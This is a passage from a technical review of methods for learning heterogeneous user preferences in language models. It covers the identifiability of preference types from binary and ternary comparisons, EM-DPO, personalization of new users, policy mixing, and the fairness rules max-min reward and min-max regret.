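EM does not solve this problem. If the developer starts it from any two opposite vectors with equal shares, the likelihood is at its maximum (given unlimited data), so EM returns the starting guess. If the guessed vectors are long, the responsibilities will be close to 0 or 1, so confident responsibilities are not evidence that the types exist.

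The shares don't have to be equal. A population with 60% at $b$ and 40% at $-b$ produces the same comparisons as one with 20% at $b$ and 80% indifferent.

Chidambaram and colleagues conclude that binary comparisons are insufficient for learning diverse preferences, however large the data set, but their counterexample supports a weaker claim. In *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved that single anonymous comparisons almost always determine a mixture of two Bradley-Terry types over five or more items, including the type shares. The exceptions, which include exactly opposite types, have measure zero, so types drawn at random from a continuous distribution would almost never be among them. In their review of the Bradley-Terry model, Fang and colleagues call this property generic identifiability, as opposed to strict identifiability,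 which allows no exceptions.

The theorem needs five items so that there are at least as many probabilities as unknowns. With $n$ items, each of the two types has $n-1$ relative scores, and the type share is also unknown, which makes $2n-1$ unknowns. The data provide one probability for each of the $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. Four items therefore give 6 probabilities for 7 unknowns, while five give 10 for 9.

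The theorem is less reassuring in practice because it covers only two types and assumes that the developer knows every pair's choice probability exactly, which would take many votes on the same few answers. Nearly opposite types are also very hard to detect. If two equally common types have margins of +2 and −1.9 on a pair, the first answer wins 50.5% of the time. Distinguishing that from an even split at the usual level of significance takes about 34,000 comparisons of that pair.

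### One choice among three answers

Opposite tastes no longer cancel when people choose from three answers. Suppose three film reviews differ only in length. Half the population gains 2 units of reward with each step from short to medium to long, and the other half loses 2. The population splits evenly on every pair of reviews. But when people choose from all three, only 12% pick the medium one, whereas a third of an indifferent population would.

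The general reason is in how a choice probability changes when one answer becomes slightly better than the others. Suppose a person is indifferent among the answers, so each has probability $p$, and one answer's reward then rises by a small amount $z$. Its probability becomes approximately

$$p + p(1-p)\,z + \tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)(1-2p)\,z^2.$$

The squared term disappears with two answers, where $p$ is one half, but remains with three, where $p$ is one third. Averaged over people, this term measures how widely their tastes spread around indifference. Binary choices lose that information when tastes are opposite.

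Fox, Kim and colleagues (2011) proved in *The random coefficients logit model is identified* that choices among several options determine the whole distribution of tastes. Chidambaram and colleagues apply the theorem to language models. With at least three answers per question and unlimited users, one choice per user is enough to determine the distribution, provided three further conditions hold.

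1. Extreme tastes are rare enough that the distribution's moments (the averages of the tastes' powers) determine it. Normal and uniform distributions qualify.
2. The answers' features vary freely in every direction, at least within a small region around zero. If longer reviews were always more upbeat, the choices could not separate a taste for length from a taste for good cheer.
3. People's tastes are unrelated to the prompts and answers they see. This is stricter than EM-DPO's assumption, which concerns only the prompts.

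Earlier results in economics required features that vary over a very large range, but Fox and colleagues showed that local variation is enough. The theorem applies to linear rewards with known features, whereas EM-DPO fits whole language models. Chidambaram and colleagues leave open the extension to more general rewards.

### Several binary choices per person

The remaining case in Chidambaram and colleagues' analysis is a person who makes many varied binary choices. Each pair of answers then gives one linear equation for $b$:

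$$b^\top v = \log \frac{P(\text{first answer})}{1 - P(\text{first answer})}.$$

If the feature differences span all $d$ dimensions, the equations have a unique solution. With 4,096 features, that takes at least 4,096 comparisons from one person. The real number would be higher, because the equations use the person's exact choice probabilities, and each label is only one draw from them.

But this is what it takes to learn one person's tastes without data from anyone else. A developer who assumes K types can pool data across people, and then even a few comparisons from each person can help. In the example of opposite tastes, if the margin on some pair is 2 in either direction, someone asked twice about that pair gives the same answer 79% of the time, compared with 50% for an indifferent person. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier method for mixtures of rankings that relies on as few as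 three comparisons known to come from the same type. The GlobalOpinionQA experiment, with 32 binary answers per user, also falls between the three cases. The argument for ternary choices is therefore strongest for data sets with one label per person, and weaker where annotator identifiers link several labels.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming a Bradley-Terry model. An even split on a question can arise because each person wavers, because two firm camps disagree, or because people with no preference had to pick something. Anonymous binary labels can't separate these explanations. Repeated labels from the same people measure the disagreement between camps, since

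$$P(\text{two people disagree}) - P(\text{one person disagrees with themselves}) = \frac{\tau}{2}.$$

Here $\tau$ is the variance across people of their average label, with the two choices coded as +1 and −1. In the example with a margin of 2, the two probabilities are 50% and 21%, so $\tau$ is 0.58. Letting people abstain shows how many have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues suggest collecting repeat answers from the same people on a small subset of the data. The formula assumes that a person's two answers are independent given their tastes, so annotators who remember their first answer would make each camp's preferences look stronger than they are.

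### The personality experiment

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the value of ternary choices with MPI, a data set of 990 short self-descriptions. Each description scores −1, 0 or +1 on one of five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. For example, "act wild and crazy" scores +1 on extraversion.

The experiment used three simulated personalities, each defined by a preference vector over these traits. P1 is (3, 0, 2, 0, −2.5), P2 is its exact opposite, and P3 is (0, 2, 0, 2, 0). P1, P2 and P3 make up 30%, 30% and 40% of the users. Each simulated user made one choice, either between two phrases under the Bradley-Terry model or among three under its multi-answer version. As in the GlobalOpinionQA test, the results for each personality come from the policy in the set with the highest average margin for that personality. Each cell gives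 the margin, then the accuracy.

| Method | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True personalities | 0.977 / 76.0% | 1.226 / 77.3% | 0.696 / 71.0% |
| EM-DPO, ternary | 0.152 / 58.4% | 0.423 / 58.4% | 0.729 / 63.4% |
| EM-DPO, binary | 0.116 / 51.5% | 0.134 / 55.0% | 0.585 / 65.1% |
| K-means clusters, ternary | 0.246 / 56.0% | 0.257 / 56.2% | 0.688 / 59.1% |
| K-means clusters, binary | 0.222 / 54.4% | 0.223 / 54.7% | 0.546 / 58.4% |
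| Single DPO | 0.031 / 53.2% | 0.020 / 51.2% | 0.228 / 66.6% |

The authors write that EM-DPO with ternary choices performs best on both margins and accuracy. Excluding the policies trained on the true personalities, this is true in four of the six columns of results. K-means with ternary data has a larger margin for P1, and both single DPO and EM-DPO with binary data are more accurate for P3.

The binary results fit the theory well. P1 and P2 cancel, so the binary data look like data from a population of 60% indifferent users and 40% P3. A single policy can therefore learn only P3's preferences. Its accuracy is 66.6% for P3 and close to chance for P1 and P2.

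The evidence for ternary choices is weaker. Averaged over the personalities, ternary data raise EM-DPO's accuracy from 57.2% to 60.1%. The paper's settings list 256 evaluation examples, so each accuracy has a standard error of about three percentage points. A choice among three phrases also provides more information than a choice between two, because the winner beats two alternatives, so a fairer comparison would give the binary version more users. The theorem doesn't strictly cover the experiment, since the phrases' scores take only three values and don't vary freely around zero.

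K-means has larger margins than EM-DPO for P1 and P2 on binary data, but this doesn't mean it found the personalities. Even if every user had chosen at random, those who happened to choose more extraverted phrases would tend to end up in the same cluster, and DPO would then train a policy on that cluster to prefer such phrases.

Even with ternary choices, EM-DPO is about 15 percentage points less accurate on average than policies trained on the true personalities. Those policies were also trained on large amounts of labeled data, so the gap reflects both not knowing the types and having less data.

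### What anonymous comparisons cannot determine

A developer who wants only one policy still has to identify the types if the goal is to maximize the average reward over them. Shirali and colleagues proved that, for any choice model in which probabilities vary continuously with rewards, anonymous comparisons can't determine even which of two answers has the higher average reward.

Suppose 70% of people prefer review A to review B by a reward margin of 1, and 30% prefer B by a margin of 4. A wins 51.7% of the comparisons, although B's average reward is higher by 0.5. A would also win 51.7% if everyone preferred it by 0.07. Anonymous data therefore determine how often each answer wins, and so the Borda count, but not how strongly each group prefers its answer.

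Shirali and colleagues then ask what the developer gains from knowing that two labels came from the same person. They train a model to predict the probability that one person makes two given choices. Let $J_1$ be the probability that a person asked twice about the same pair picks the first answer both times, and $J_2$ the probability that they pick it once and then the other. The variance across types of the margin is then approximately

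$$V = \frac{J_1 - (J_1 + J_2)^2}{\sigma'(\bar\Delta)^2},$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the average margin. The numerator is the variance across people of their choice probability, which is a quarter of Saravanan and colleagues' $\tau$. Dividing by the squared slope of the sigmoid converts it into a variance of margins. Without linked labels, no standard loss-minimizing estimator can recover this variance.

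DPO models the population's choice probability as $\sigma(\bar\Delta)$. Shirali and colleagues add the correction $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,V$. In a simulation with three types that had different favorite answers, plain DPO ranked the compromise in the middle above the answers on either side, although those had the highest average reward. Adding the correction reversed this ranking.

Linking two labels improves the approximation but doesn't remove the problem. In the example of reviews A and B, two equally common types that choose A with probabilities 0.84 and 0.19 would produce the same statistics for single labels and for repeated pairs of labels. In that population, A has the higher average reward.

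Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, worked out how many repeats are enough. If $p$ is a person's probability of choosing A, their margin is

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{p^k - (1-p)^k}{k}.$$

With $d$ repeats of the same question, the developer can estimate the first $d$ terms of this series without bias and average them over people. For reviews A and B, the sum ranks the wrong review higher with up to four repeats and the right one higher with five or more. In general, the number of repeats needed in the worst case grows with the logarithm of $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap in average reward, and no method can do better.

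That number is small, but few data sets have it. Aiyer and Shao note that a January 2024 data set from LM Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three each on average. A K-type model can work with fewer repeats of each question because it also links a person's answers to different questions, but this makes it depend on its assumptions about the types.

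Training a policy directly isn't easy even when every type labels each comparison. For this case, Shirali and colleagues constructed a DPO-style loss that finds the policy with the highest average reward, but it uses only the comparisons on which all types agree. They proved that with more than three types, any such loss has to discard the rest, which would be seven in eight comparisons if four types each chose at random. They suggest instead learning a reward model for each type, relabeling the data with the average reward, and then running DPO.

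### Choosing K and finding the best fit

Chidambaram and colleagues choose the number of types, K, with a validation set of many preferences from a small, diverse group of users. The margins favored four types on both data sets, although they generated the MPI data from three.

This is probably because their best-policy measure favors larger sets of policies. The maximum training likelihood has a similar bias, since it can't fall as K grows: one type can always be split into two identical ones. A better test is the probability that the whole mixture assigns to the complete records of new annotators, because it doesn't involve picking a policy after seeing the results.

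No test of fit can determine the number of types, K, if the data don't identify it. For example, with one binary choice per user, a two-type model of MPI (60% indifferent users and 40% P3) predicts the choices exactly as well as the true three-type model.

Even when the data are sufficient to identify the types, EM can miss them by stopping at a local optimum, and K-means initialization gives it only one starting point. Running EM from several starting points would help show whether the problem lies in the optimization or the data. If the runs end with different likelihoods, some have stopped at a local optimum, and the developer can keep the run with the highest likelihood. If they end with different types but the same likelihood, the data are probably insufficient to distinguish between those types.

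### Discrete types or a continuum

The most basic objection is that there may be no types, because preferences vary continuously. Chidambaram and colleagues accept this and use K types only as a convenient approximation. Fox and colleagues' theorem covers continuous distributions as well as discrete ones, so identification doesn't require types, although training K policies does.

A good fit with K types is weak evidence that the population has K types. Suppose people's probabilities of choosing review A are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If each person answers three times, the answers have exactly the same distribution as they would with two equally common types that choose A with probabilities 0.79 and 0.21. Telling the two populations apart requires at least four answers per person.

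The approximation gets worse as people differ in more independent ways. Four types can cover a range of tastes for length fairly closely, but dividing each of the five personality traits into four levels would take 1,024 types, far more than anyone would train policies for. K policies therefore serve people well only if most of the variation lies along a few directions.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, model how much people disagree directly, giving each answer a mean reward and a variance instead of K separate rewards. Pairwise choices don't fully identify this model either, because doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. Labeling individual answers by whether they pass a low and a high quality threshold fixes the scale. The variance then shows how much people disagree about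 an answer, but not which people like it, so the model can't replace types when the goal is to train different policies for different people.

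## Serving a user who was not in the training data

Training produces K policies or K reward heads, but most later users will not have supplied any of the training comparisons. To serve a new user, the developer has to estimate that person's type or blend of types, and then generate text that fits.

### Assigning a newcomer from a few comparisons

Before a new user has made any choices, the type shares are the best guess at their type. The developer then shows the user a few pairs of answers, records their choices and applies the responsibility formula from EM, keeping the trained models and the shares fixed. The models weren't trained on these choices, so memorized wording can't inflate the responsibilities the way it can for the original annotators.

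Suppose type A picks a certain kind of answer with probability 0.65 and type B picks it with probability 0.42. For a newcomer of type A, one comparison raises the log-odds of A by an average of

$$0.65 \log \frac{0.65}{0.42} + 0.35 \log \frac{0.35}{0.58} \approx 0.107,$$

measured in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. A responsibility of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, or log-odds of 2.94. From an even start, that takes about 27 comparisons. If type A makes up only 20% of the population, it takes about 40.

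These are averages, and individual choices are noisy. After 27 comparisons, only about half of type A newcomers would have passed 95%. Getting nine in ten of them past 95% would take about 75 comparisons.

Few users would answer that many questions, but the developer can ask fewer by choosing the pairs well. If type A picks an answer with probability 0.8 and type B picks it with probability 0.2, each comparison yields 0.83 nats, and about four comparisons are enough. The trained models predict these probabilities for any pair, so the developer can search in advance for pairs on which the types disagree most.

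EM-DPO needs more forward passes than a mixture of reward models to score a new user's comparisons. Scoring a comparison by log-ratios requires running both answers through all K policies and the reference policy. With four types, that is 10 passes per comparison, or 270 for 27 comparisons. One trunk with K reward heads needs two passes per comparison, or 54 in total. This difference matters when the comparisons come from each person's own conversations. If every newcomer answers the same questions, the developer can compute the margins once and store them, which removes the difference.

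Researchers have hardly tested this kind of assignment. Chidambaram and colleagues didn't test it, because they picked the best policy for each known group. Chakraborty and colleagues did cluster users held out from training, but their simulated groups followed opposite instructions, so each comparison probably gave far more information than in the 0.65 and 0.42 example.

### Routing without comparisons

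A developer can skip the questions if other information about the new user predicts their type. MoE-DPO's gating network already predicts the weights of its policies from the prompt. Bohne and colleagues point out that it could also take user metadata as input without any change to the policies, but they did not test this. EM-DPO assumes that prompts are unrelated to a user's type. If that is true, metadata would be essential, because a network that takes only the prompt as input can do no better than weighting the policies by each type's overall share.

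MiCRo's second training stage uses a written context, such as a statement that the user cares about scientific rigor. Shen and colleagues fine-tune the router on 50 comparisons per quality, each with its context. For each comparison, they update the weight of head $k$ from $w_k$ to

$$w_k' = \frac{w_k\, e^{-L_k/\tau}}{\sum_j w_j\, e^{-L_j/\tau}},$$

where $L_k$ is the negative log-probability that head $k$ gives to the recorded choice and $\tau$ is a constant. With $\tau = 1$, this is the responsibility formula for a single comparison. They then train the router to predict the updated weights from the prompt and context, so a newcomer has to supply only the context.

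Shen and colleagues also tried reweighting the same heads directly from 16 labeled comparisons per quality. The table gives the average accuracy on each data set.

| Model | Information about the user | HelpSteer2 | RPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward | None | 0.763 | 0.659 |
| MiCRo with router | Written context | 0.783 | 0.822 |
| MiCRo heads, reweighted | 16 labeled comparisons | 0.788 | 0.897 |

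On RPR, 16 comparisons helped more than a description of what the user wanted, while on HelpSteer2 the two helped about equally. It is less clear how much the router adds to a mixture with fixed weights, because the nine scores that Shen and colleagues report for fixed weights on RPR are identical to those they report for a model trained on HelpSteer2. One of the two rows is probably a copying error.

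These contexts state the user's criterion explicitly, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the contexts are partly synthetic. Knowing a person's age or country would help much less in predicting how they judge answers.

A newcomer's own writing is another possible source. *CARD* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) turns each user's text history into an embedding, groups the embeddings with K-means and trains one adapter (a small set of added weights) per cluster. A newcomer gets the adapter of the nearest cluster. CARD then fits a vector of 128 numbers to the individual, using pairs in which the user's own text is preferred to the cluster adapter's text for the same prompt. During generation, this vector adjusts the scores of the most likely next tokens.

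Song and colleagues tested both parts on LaMP, a benchmark of personalized writing tasks. The scores below are ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with what the user wrote.

| Method | News headlines | Scholarly titles | Tweet paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 0.146 | 0.425 | 0.497 |
| Cluster adapter only | 0.148 | 0.428 | 0.498 |
| User vector only | 0.207 | 0.449 | 0.507 |
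| Both | 0.218 | 0.459 | 0.521 |

Measured by word overlap, assigning a user to a cluster achieves almost nothing on its own, and most of the gain comes from the individual vector. But with the cluster adapter alone, personalization scores from a language model judge were 50% to 67% higher than without personalization, and those from human judges were 70% to 94% higher. Word overlap probably misses changes in style that readers notice.

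CARD needs little history, since its score on headlines was still about 0.216 with only five past texts per user. But it clusters people by what they have written, which may reflect their topics as much as their tastes, and its adapters learn to imitate text instead of fitting choices. The results show that a text history can replace a questionnaire for matching someone's writing style, but they leave open whether it reveals which answers the person would prefer to read.

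### Users between two types

The responsibility formula assumes that every newcomer belongs to exactly one type. Suppose a newcomer picks the answer in the earlier example 56% of the time, between type B's 42% and type A's 65%. Their choices fit type A slightly better, and this advantage accumulates with each comparison. After about 130 comparisons, the responsibility for type A would typically reach 95%, although the person is not much closer to A than to B. A responsibility measures how certain the assignment is, so it is a poor estimate of how much of each type's taste a person shares.

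To estimate a blend, the developer can fit the weights directly. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, write a user's reward as

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{k} w_k\, r_k(x,y), \qquad w_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_k w_k = 1.$$

In the reward-mixture approach, the developer learns the shared reward functions $r_k$ and the training users' weights together. For a new user, the developer freezes the reward functions and finds the weights that make that user's recorded choices most probable. A standard solver can find the best weights, as it can when fitting a reward head on a frozen trunk. A user who belongs wholly to one type is a special case with one weight equal to 1. The same fit works in the policy-mixture approach if the developer replaces each $r_k$ with the implicit reward of policy $k$.

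Estimating where a user falls between two types takes many more comparisons than choosing one type. In the 0.65 and 0.42 example, 27 comparisons leave a standard error of about 0.4 on type A's weight, which can only range from 0 to 1. Reducing the error to 0.1 takes about 450 comparisons, or about 50 with the more informative pairs. Discrete types are therefore useful for new users who answer few questions, even if the population varies continuously.

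### Averaging probabilities and averaging rewards

A developer who has a newcomer's weights on the annotator types can use them to average either the types' policy probabilities or their rewards. Suppose there are three possible answers, the reference policy gives each the same probability, and $\beta = 1$. Type A's rewards for the answers are 3, 2 and 0, and type B's are 0, 2 and 3. The newcomer has a weight of one half on each type.

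| Answer | Policy A | Policy B | Average of probabilities | Average of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's favorite | 71% | 4% | 37% | 27% |
| Compromise | 26% | 26% | 26% | 45% |
| B's favorite | 4% | 71% | 37% | 27% |

Averaging the policies' probabilities gives the compromise answer a probability of 26%, because neither policy produces it more often than that. Averaging the rewards gives the three answers rewards of 1.5, 2 and 1.5, so the compromise has the highest reward and its probability rises to 45%.

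Reward averaging is the better choice under the KL-regularized objective, since it gives the policy that Shirali and colleagues derive as optimal for an average reward. It is also better when the developer is unsure which type a newcomer belongs to. The responsibilities are then the right weights, because the expected reward is the average of the types' rewards weighted by the responsibilities.

A developer who has K policies doesn't need explicit rewards to do this. Substituting the policies' implicit rewards into the formula for the KL-regularized optimum gives

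$$\pi_w(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \prod_{k} \left(\frac{\pi_k(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{w_k}.$$

Averaging rewards therefore means multiplying the policies' probability ratios, each raised to its weight. If the weights add up to 1, the reference policy cancels, leaving the product of the $\pi_k^{w_k}$. An answer with a very low probability under one policy has a low product even if its probability is high under another.

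Probability averaging, which Bohne and colleagues use to define their mixture policy, is easier to carry out. The developer draws one type at random according to the weights and uses that type's policy to generate the whole answer. In the example, the new user would get one of the two extreme answers 74% of the time.

The product of the policies is harder to generate from, because normalizing it exactly requires a sum over all possible answers. A faster method multiplies the policies' probabilities for the next token, normalizes over the vocabulary, draws a token and repeats. This is an approximation, since it ignores how much the policies will disagree later in the answer.

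The error can be large. Suppose both extreme answers begin with "The" and the compromise begins with "This". Each policy gives "This" a probability of 26%, so the token-by-token product does too, and the advantage of reward averaging disappears. The exact product gives "This" 45%, because the policies disagree sharply about what should follow "The", so both extreme answers have a low product. If the three answers began with different words, the token-by-token method would be exact.

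### Mixing finished policies with MPO

*MPO* uses this product in a method called Mixing Preference Optimization. The developer first trains one policy per objective, using either RLHF or DPO, and then combines the policies using a set of weights. If the weights are already known, no further optimization is necessary, so a new user's fitted weights could be put directly into the formula.

MPO can also choose the weights, aiming to help the objective that the combined policy serves worst. It does this by minimizing the average of $\log Z$ over prompts, where $Z$ is the sum of the product over all answers. The algorithm starts from equal weights. In each step, it draws a prompt, samples 40 answers from the reference policy to estimate how $\log Z$ changes with each weight, and adjusts the weights without changing the policies.

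Because the samples come from the reference policy, the estimate has to divide each answer's product by its probability under that policy. The formula in the text includes this division, but the pseudocode omits it, so implementing the pseudocode literally would overweight answers that the reference policy generates often.

The main experiment combined three DPO policies for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor, all trained from Qwen 2.5-7B. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compared the answers with those of the reference policy. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won, leaving out ties.

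| Method | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPO, $\beta = 0.5$ | 54.9 | 53.1 | 57.1 |
| MaxMin-RLHF, $\beta = 0.5$ | 46.1 | 53.8 | 54.8 |
| MPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 46.3 | 53.1 | 54.1 |
| MaxMin-RLHF, $\beta = 0.1$ | 44.6 | 56.1 | 51.4 |

MPO did better than MaxMin-RLHF on helpfulness and humor, and slightly worse on harmlessness. At $\beta = 0.1$, both methods were less helpful than the reference policy. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing policies, because MPO's policies were trained on human comparisons with DPO, while MaxMin-RLHF used three ready-made reward models, two of them based on GPT-2 Large. The three objectives were known in advance, and the paper leaves hidden preferences to future work.

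### Steering generation with one user's weights

Explicit reward heads can also serve an individual without a new training run. In best-of-N sampling, an existing policy generates N answers, the heads score them using the user's weights, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) lists this as an alternative to training a policy on a reward inferred from the user's comparisons. Best-of-N sampling works only if the policy already generates suitable answers often enough. If 1% of its answers suit the user, a batch of 16 has a 15% chance of containing at least one.

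Guided decoding, as in CARD, changes the token probabilities while the model writes. It can reach answers that a small batch of answers would miss. But reward heads score finished answers, so the method has to estimate how well each unfinished answer will turn out, and errors in that estimate affect the rest of the answer.

Neither method can make up for a missing reward head. Sargood, Gallup and colleagues (2026), in *Steered Not Stirred*, study how to combine several imperfect rewards, using a small set of human judgments, to steer a model toward a reward that it can't query during generation. In the notation used here, when steering is mild (a large $\beta$), the distance between the ideal policy and the steered one is approximately

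$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_u \,\|\, \pi_w) \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(r_u - r_w)}{2\beta^2},$$

where $r_u$ is the user's true reward, $r_w$ is the fitted combination, and the variance is over the reference policy's answers. More comparisons reduce the part of this error that comes from poorly chosen weights. The rest comes from whatever the heads don't measure, and no choice of weights can remove it.

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) carried the procedure through to generated text in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. Their system, PReF, uses a weighted sum of base rewards, as LoRe does, but the weights don't have to be positive or add up to 1. A new user answers 10 to 20 questions, each a choice between two responses, which PReF selects one at a time. After each choice, it finds the combination of base rewards about which the user's choices so far give the least information,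 and generates two responses that differ in that combination. The fitted weights then guide generation without changing the language model's parameters.

With simulated users, PReF needed only five answers from a newcomer to predict their choices better than a standard reward model did. In a test with real people, its personalized responses won 67% of comparisons against GPT-4o's default responses. This is good evidence that a short questionnaire can improve what a newcomer receives. But because the test used unpersonalized responses as the baseline, it doesn't show how much individual weights improve on the policy for the person's type.

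Tests with real people are valuable here because, as Bose and colleagues explain, offline data sets don't record how their users would judge newly generated answers. Researchers usually rely on automatic judges instead, but these are often trained on pooled preferences and so tend to favor majority tastes. A method could therefore serve a minority user well and still get a low score.

Personalization without explicit rewards is also possible. As its full title indicates, *Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (2024) adapts both rewards and policies with neural processes, which are networks that make predictions for a new case from a small set of examples. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs*, train an encoder that turns one to eight of a user's past interactions into a vector $z$. This vector rescales the directions of a shared adapter, whose change to a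 weight matrix is

$$\Delta W = B\, \mathrm{diag}(z)\, A,$$

with the same matrices $A$ and $B$ for everyone. A newcomer needs no training run of their own. When Chen and colleagues moved gradually from one user's vector to another's, the model's performance shifted smoothly from the first user to the second, so the method can also represent people who fall between two tastes.

The benefit of a single interaction depended on the dataset. On HiCUPID, a benchmark for personal assistants, the score for personalized content rose from 3.57 without personalization to 5.95 after one interaction. On PRISM, which records real people's ratings of their conversations with language models, it rose only from 4.18 to 4.28. Eight interactions raised the PRISM score to 5.79, but placing the same eight in the unmodified model's prompt gave 5.84.

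## Making one policy that serves every type

A developer can't always learn a user's type, because people may use a product without an account or ask one question and leave. A company may also want to release the same model to everyone. In either case, a single policy has to serve users of every type.

A single policy can't give all users their favorite answer when their tastes conflict. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an example with two equally common types and two answers. Each type gets a utility of 1 from its favorite answer and 0 from the other. A policy that receives the user's type as input can give everyone a utility of 1. Without that input, the average utility is one half, however often the policy gives each answer. The developer therefore needs a rule for dividing the loss between the types.

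### Two fairness rules

MaxMin-RLHF maximizes the reward of the worst-off type. If $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_k]$ is type $k$'s average reward over the prompts and the policy's answers, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \Big\{ \min_{k}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_k] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \Big\}.$$

EM-DPO's second stage instead minimizes the largest regret. Type $k$'s regret is the reward it loses compared with its own policy $\pi_k$:

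$$R_k(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}[r_k] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_k], \qquad \min_{\pi}\; \Big\{ \max_{k}\, [R_k(\pi)]^{+} + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \Big\},$$

where $[z]^+$ is $z$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

In the 2024 version of their paper, Chidambaram and colleagues illustrated the difference with two types and three options.

| Option | Reward, type 1 | Reward, type 2 | Lowest reward | Largest regret |
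|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 | 9 |

Max-min reward picks option 3, which raises type 1's reward by 0.01 and lowers type 2's by 9 compared with option 2. Min-max regret picks option 2. If we let the policy randomize and ignore the KL penalty, max-min reward still always picks option 3, and min-max regret picks option 2 about 99.9% of the time.

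### Comparing reward levels across types

Max-min reward needs a common zero point for the types' rewards, which comparisons don't provide. Adding 5 to all of type 1's rewards in the example doesn't change any predicted choice. But the three options' lowest rewards across types become 0, 5.01 and 1, so max-min reward now picks option 2.

Regret doesn't have this problem. Both policies in the formula answer the same prompts, so any term that depends only on the prompt has the same average under each and cancels.

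Subtracting each type's average reward under the reference policy, as described earlier, makes max-min reward maximize the smallest improvement over the reference, but the two rules still aren't equivalent. Suppose the reference policy picks the three options equally often. Type 1's improvements are then −0.01, 0 and 0.01, and type 2's are −3.67, 6.33 and −2.67. If the policy must pick one option, max-min reward now picks option 2. If it can randomize, it picks option 3 about 70% of the time, which gives each type an improvement of 0.007. Type 2 gives up almost all of its possible improvement of 6.33 so that type 1 can gain 0.007.

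A theorem in *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) supports a similar conclusion. It states that the group with the lowest reward is the one whose rewards have the highest entropy when converted into a probability distribution over answers. High entropy means the group has no strong favorites. Adding a constant to a group's rewards changes their level but not this distribution, so the theorem can hold only under a convention that fixes the zero point of each group's rewards.

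Regret still requires a common unit. If we multiply type 1's rewards by 1,000, they become 0, 10 and 20. The largest regret is then 10 for option 2 and 9 for option 3, so min-max regret switches to option 3. The Bradley-Terry model supplies a unit, but it measures how consistently people choose, which depends on more than how much they care. Liu and colleagues point out that annotators also differ in expertise and attention. If two types care equally but one labels more carefully, the careful type will appear to have larger regrets. Dividing by the standard deviation would remove this difference, but it would also remove real differences in how much the types care.

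Asking annotators for scores doesn't solve the problem either. *PEBS* (2026) notes that people use the same 0–100 scale differently, so a model fitted to pooled scores describes an average rater who doesn't match any real person. Statistical methods can adjust for each rater's habits, but they can't distinguish someone who is easy to please from someone who gives higher scores for the same level of satisfaction.

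Developers can also choose a common measure themselves. *APPA* (2026) gives each group a score from 0 to 1 on every test question, averages over the questions, and reports both the mean and the minimum across groups. The minimum is meaningful if people accept that equal scores mean the groups are served equally well.

### The egalitarian case for max-min reward

Chakraborty and colleagues base their rule on the egalitarian principle, discussed by the economist Amartya Sen, that society should maximize the utility of its worst-off member. When reward levels are comparable, this principle has an advantage over regret.

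Suppose the reward is the percentage of a user's questions that the model answers usefully. Speakers of a rare language get useful answers 10% of the time and could get 20% at best, while English speakers get 70% and could get 90%. The regrets are 10 and 20 percentage points, so min-max regret prioritizes the English speakers, who are already far better off, whereas max-min reward prioritizes the speakers of the rare language.

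The same argument can support option 3 in the 2024 example. If the reward levels are real, type 1 is worse off than type 2 under both option 2 and option 3, and an egalitarian will want to help type 1 even if that makes type 2 much worse off.

Regret also depends on options that the policy doesn't choose. Suppose type A gets rewards of 0 and 2 from two answers, and type B gets 3 and 0. The answers' largest regrets are 2 and 3, so min-max regret picks the first. Adding a third answer, with a reward of 5 for A and −10 for B, changes the largest regrets of the original two to 5 and 3, so min-max regret switches to the second answer even though the rewards of the original two haven't changed. Max-min reward ranks any two answers using only their own rewards.

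These are good reasons to prefer max-min reward when the developer can measure how well each type is served. When the developer has only comparisons, regret is easier to justify because it doesn't depend on reward levels, which comparisons can't provide.

### Computing regret from log-ratios

EM-DPO can compute regret without a reward model. Since terms that depend only on the prompt cancel, policy $k$'s implicit reward can stand in for $r_k$ in the definition of regret:

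$$R_k(\pi) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi_k(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi_k(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

Both terms use policy $k$'s log-ratios. The first averages them over answers that policy $k$ generates, and the second over answers that the shared policy generates. If the averages are 30 and 12 and $\beta = 0.1$, the regret is 1.8.

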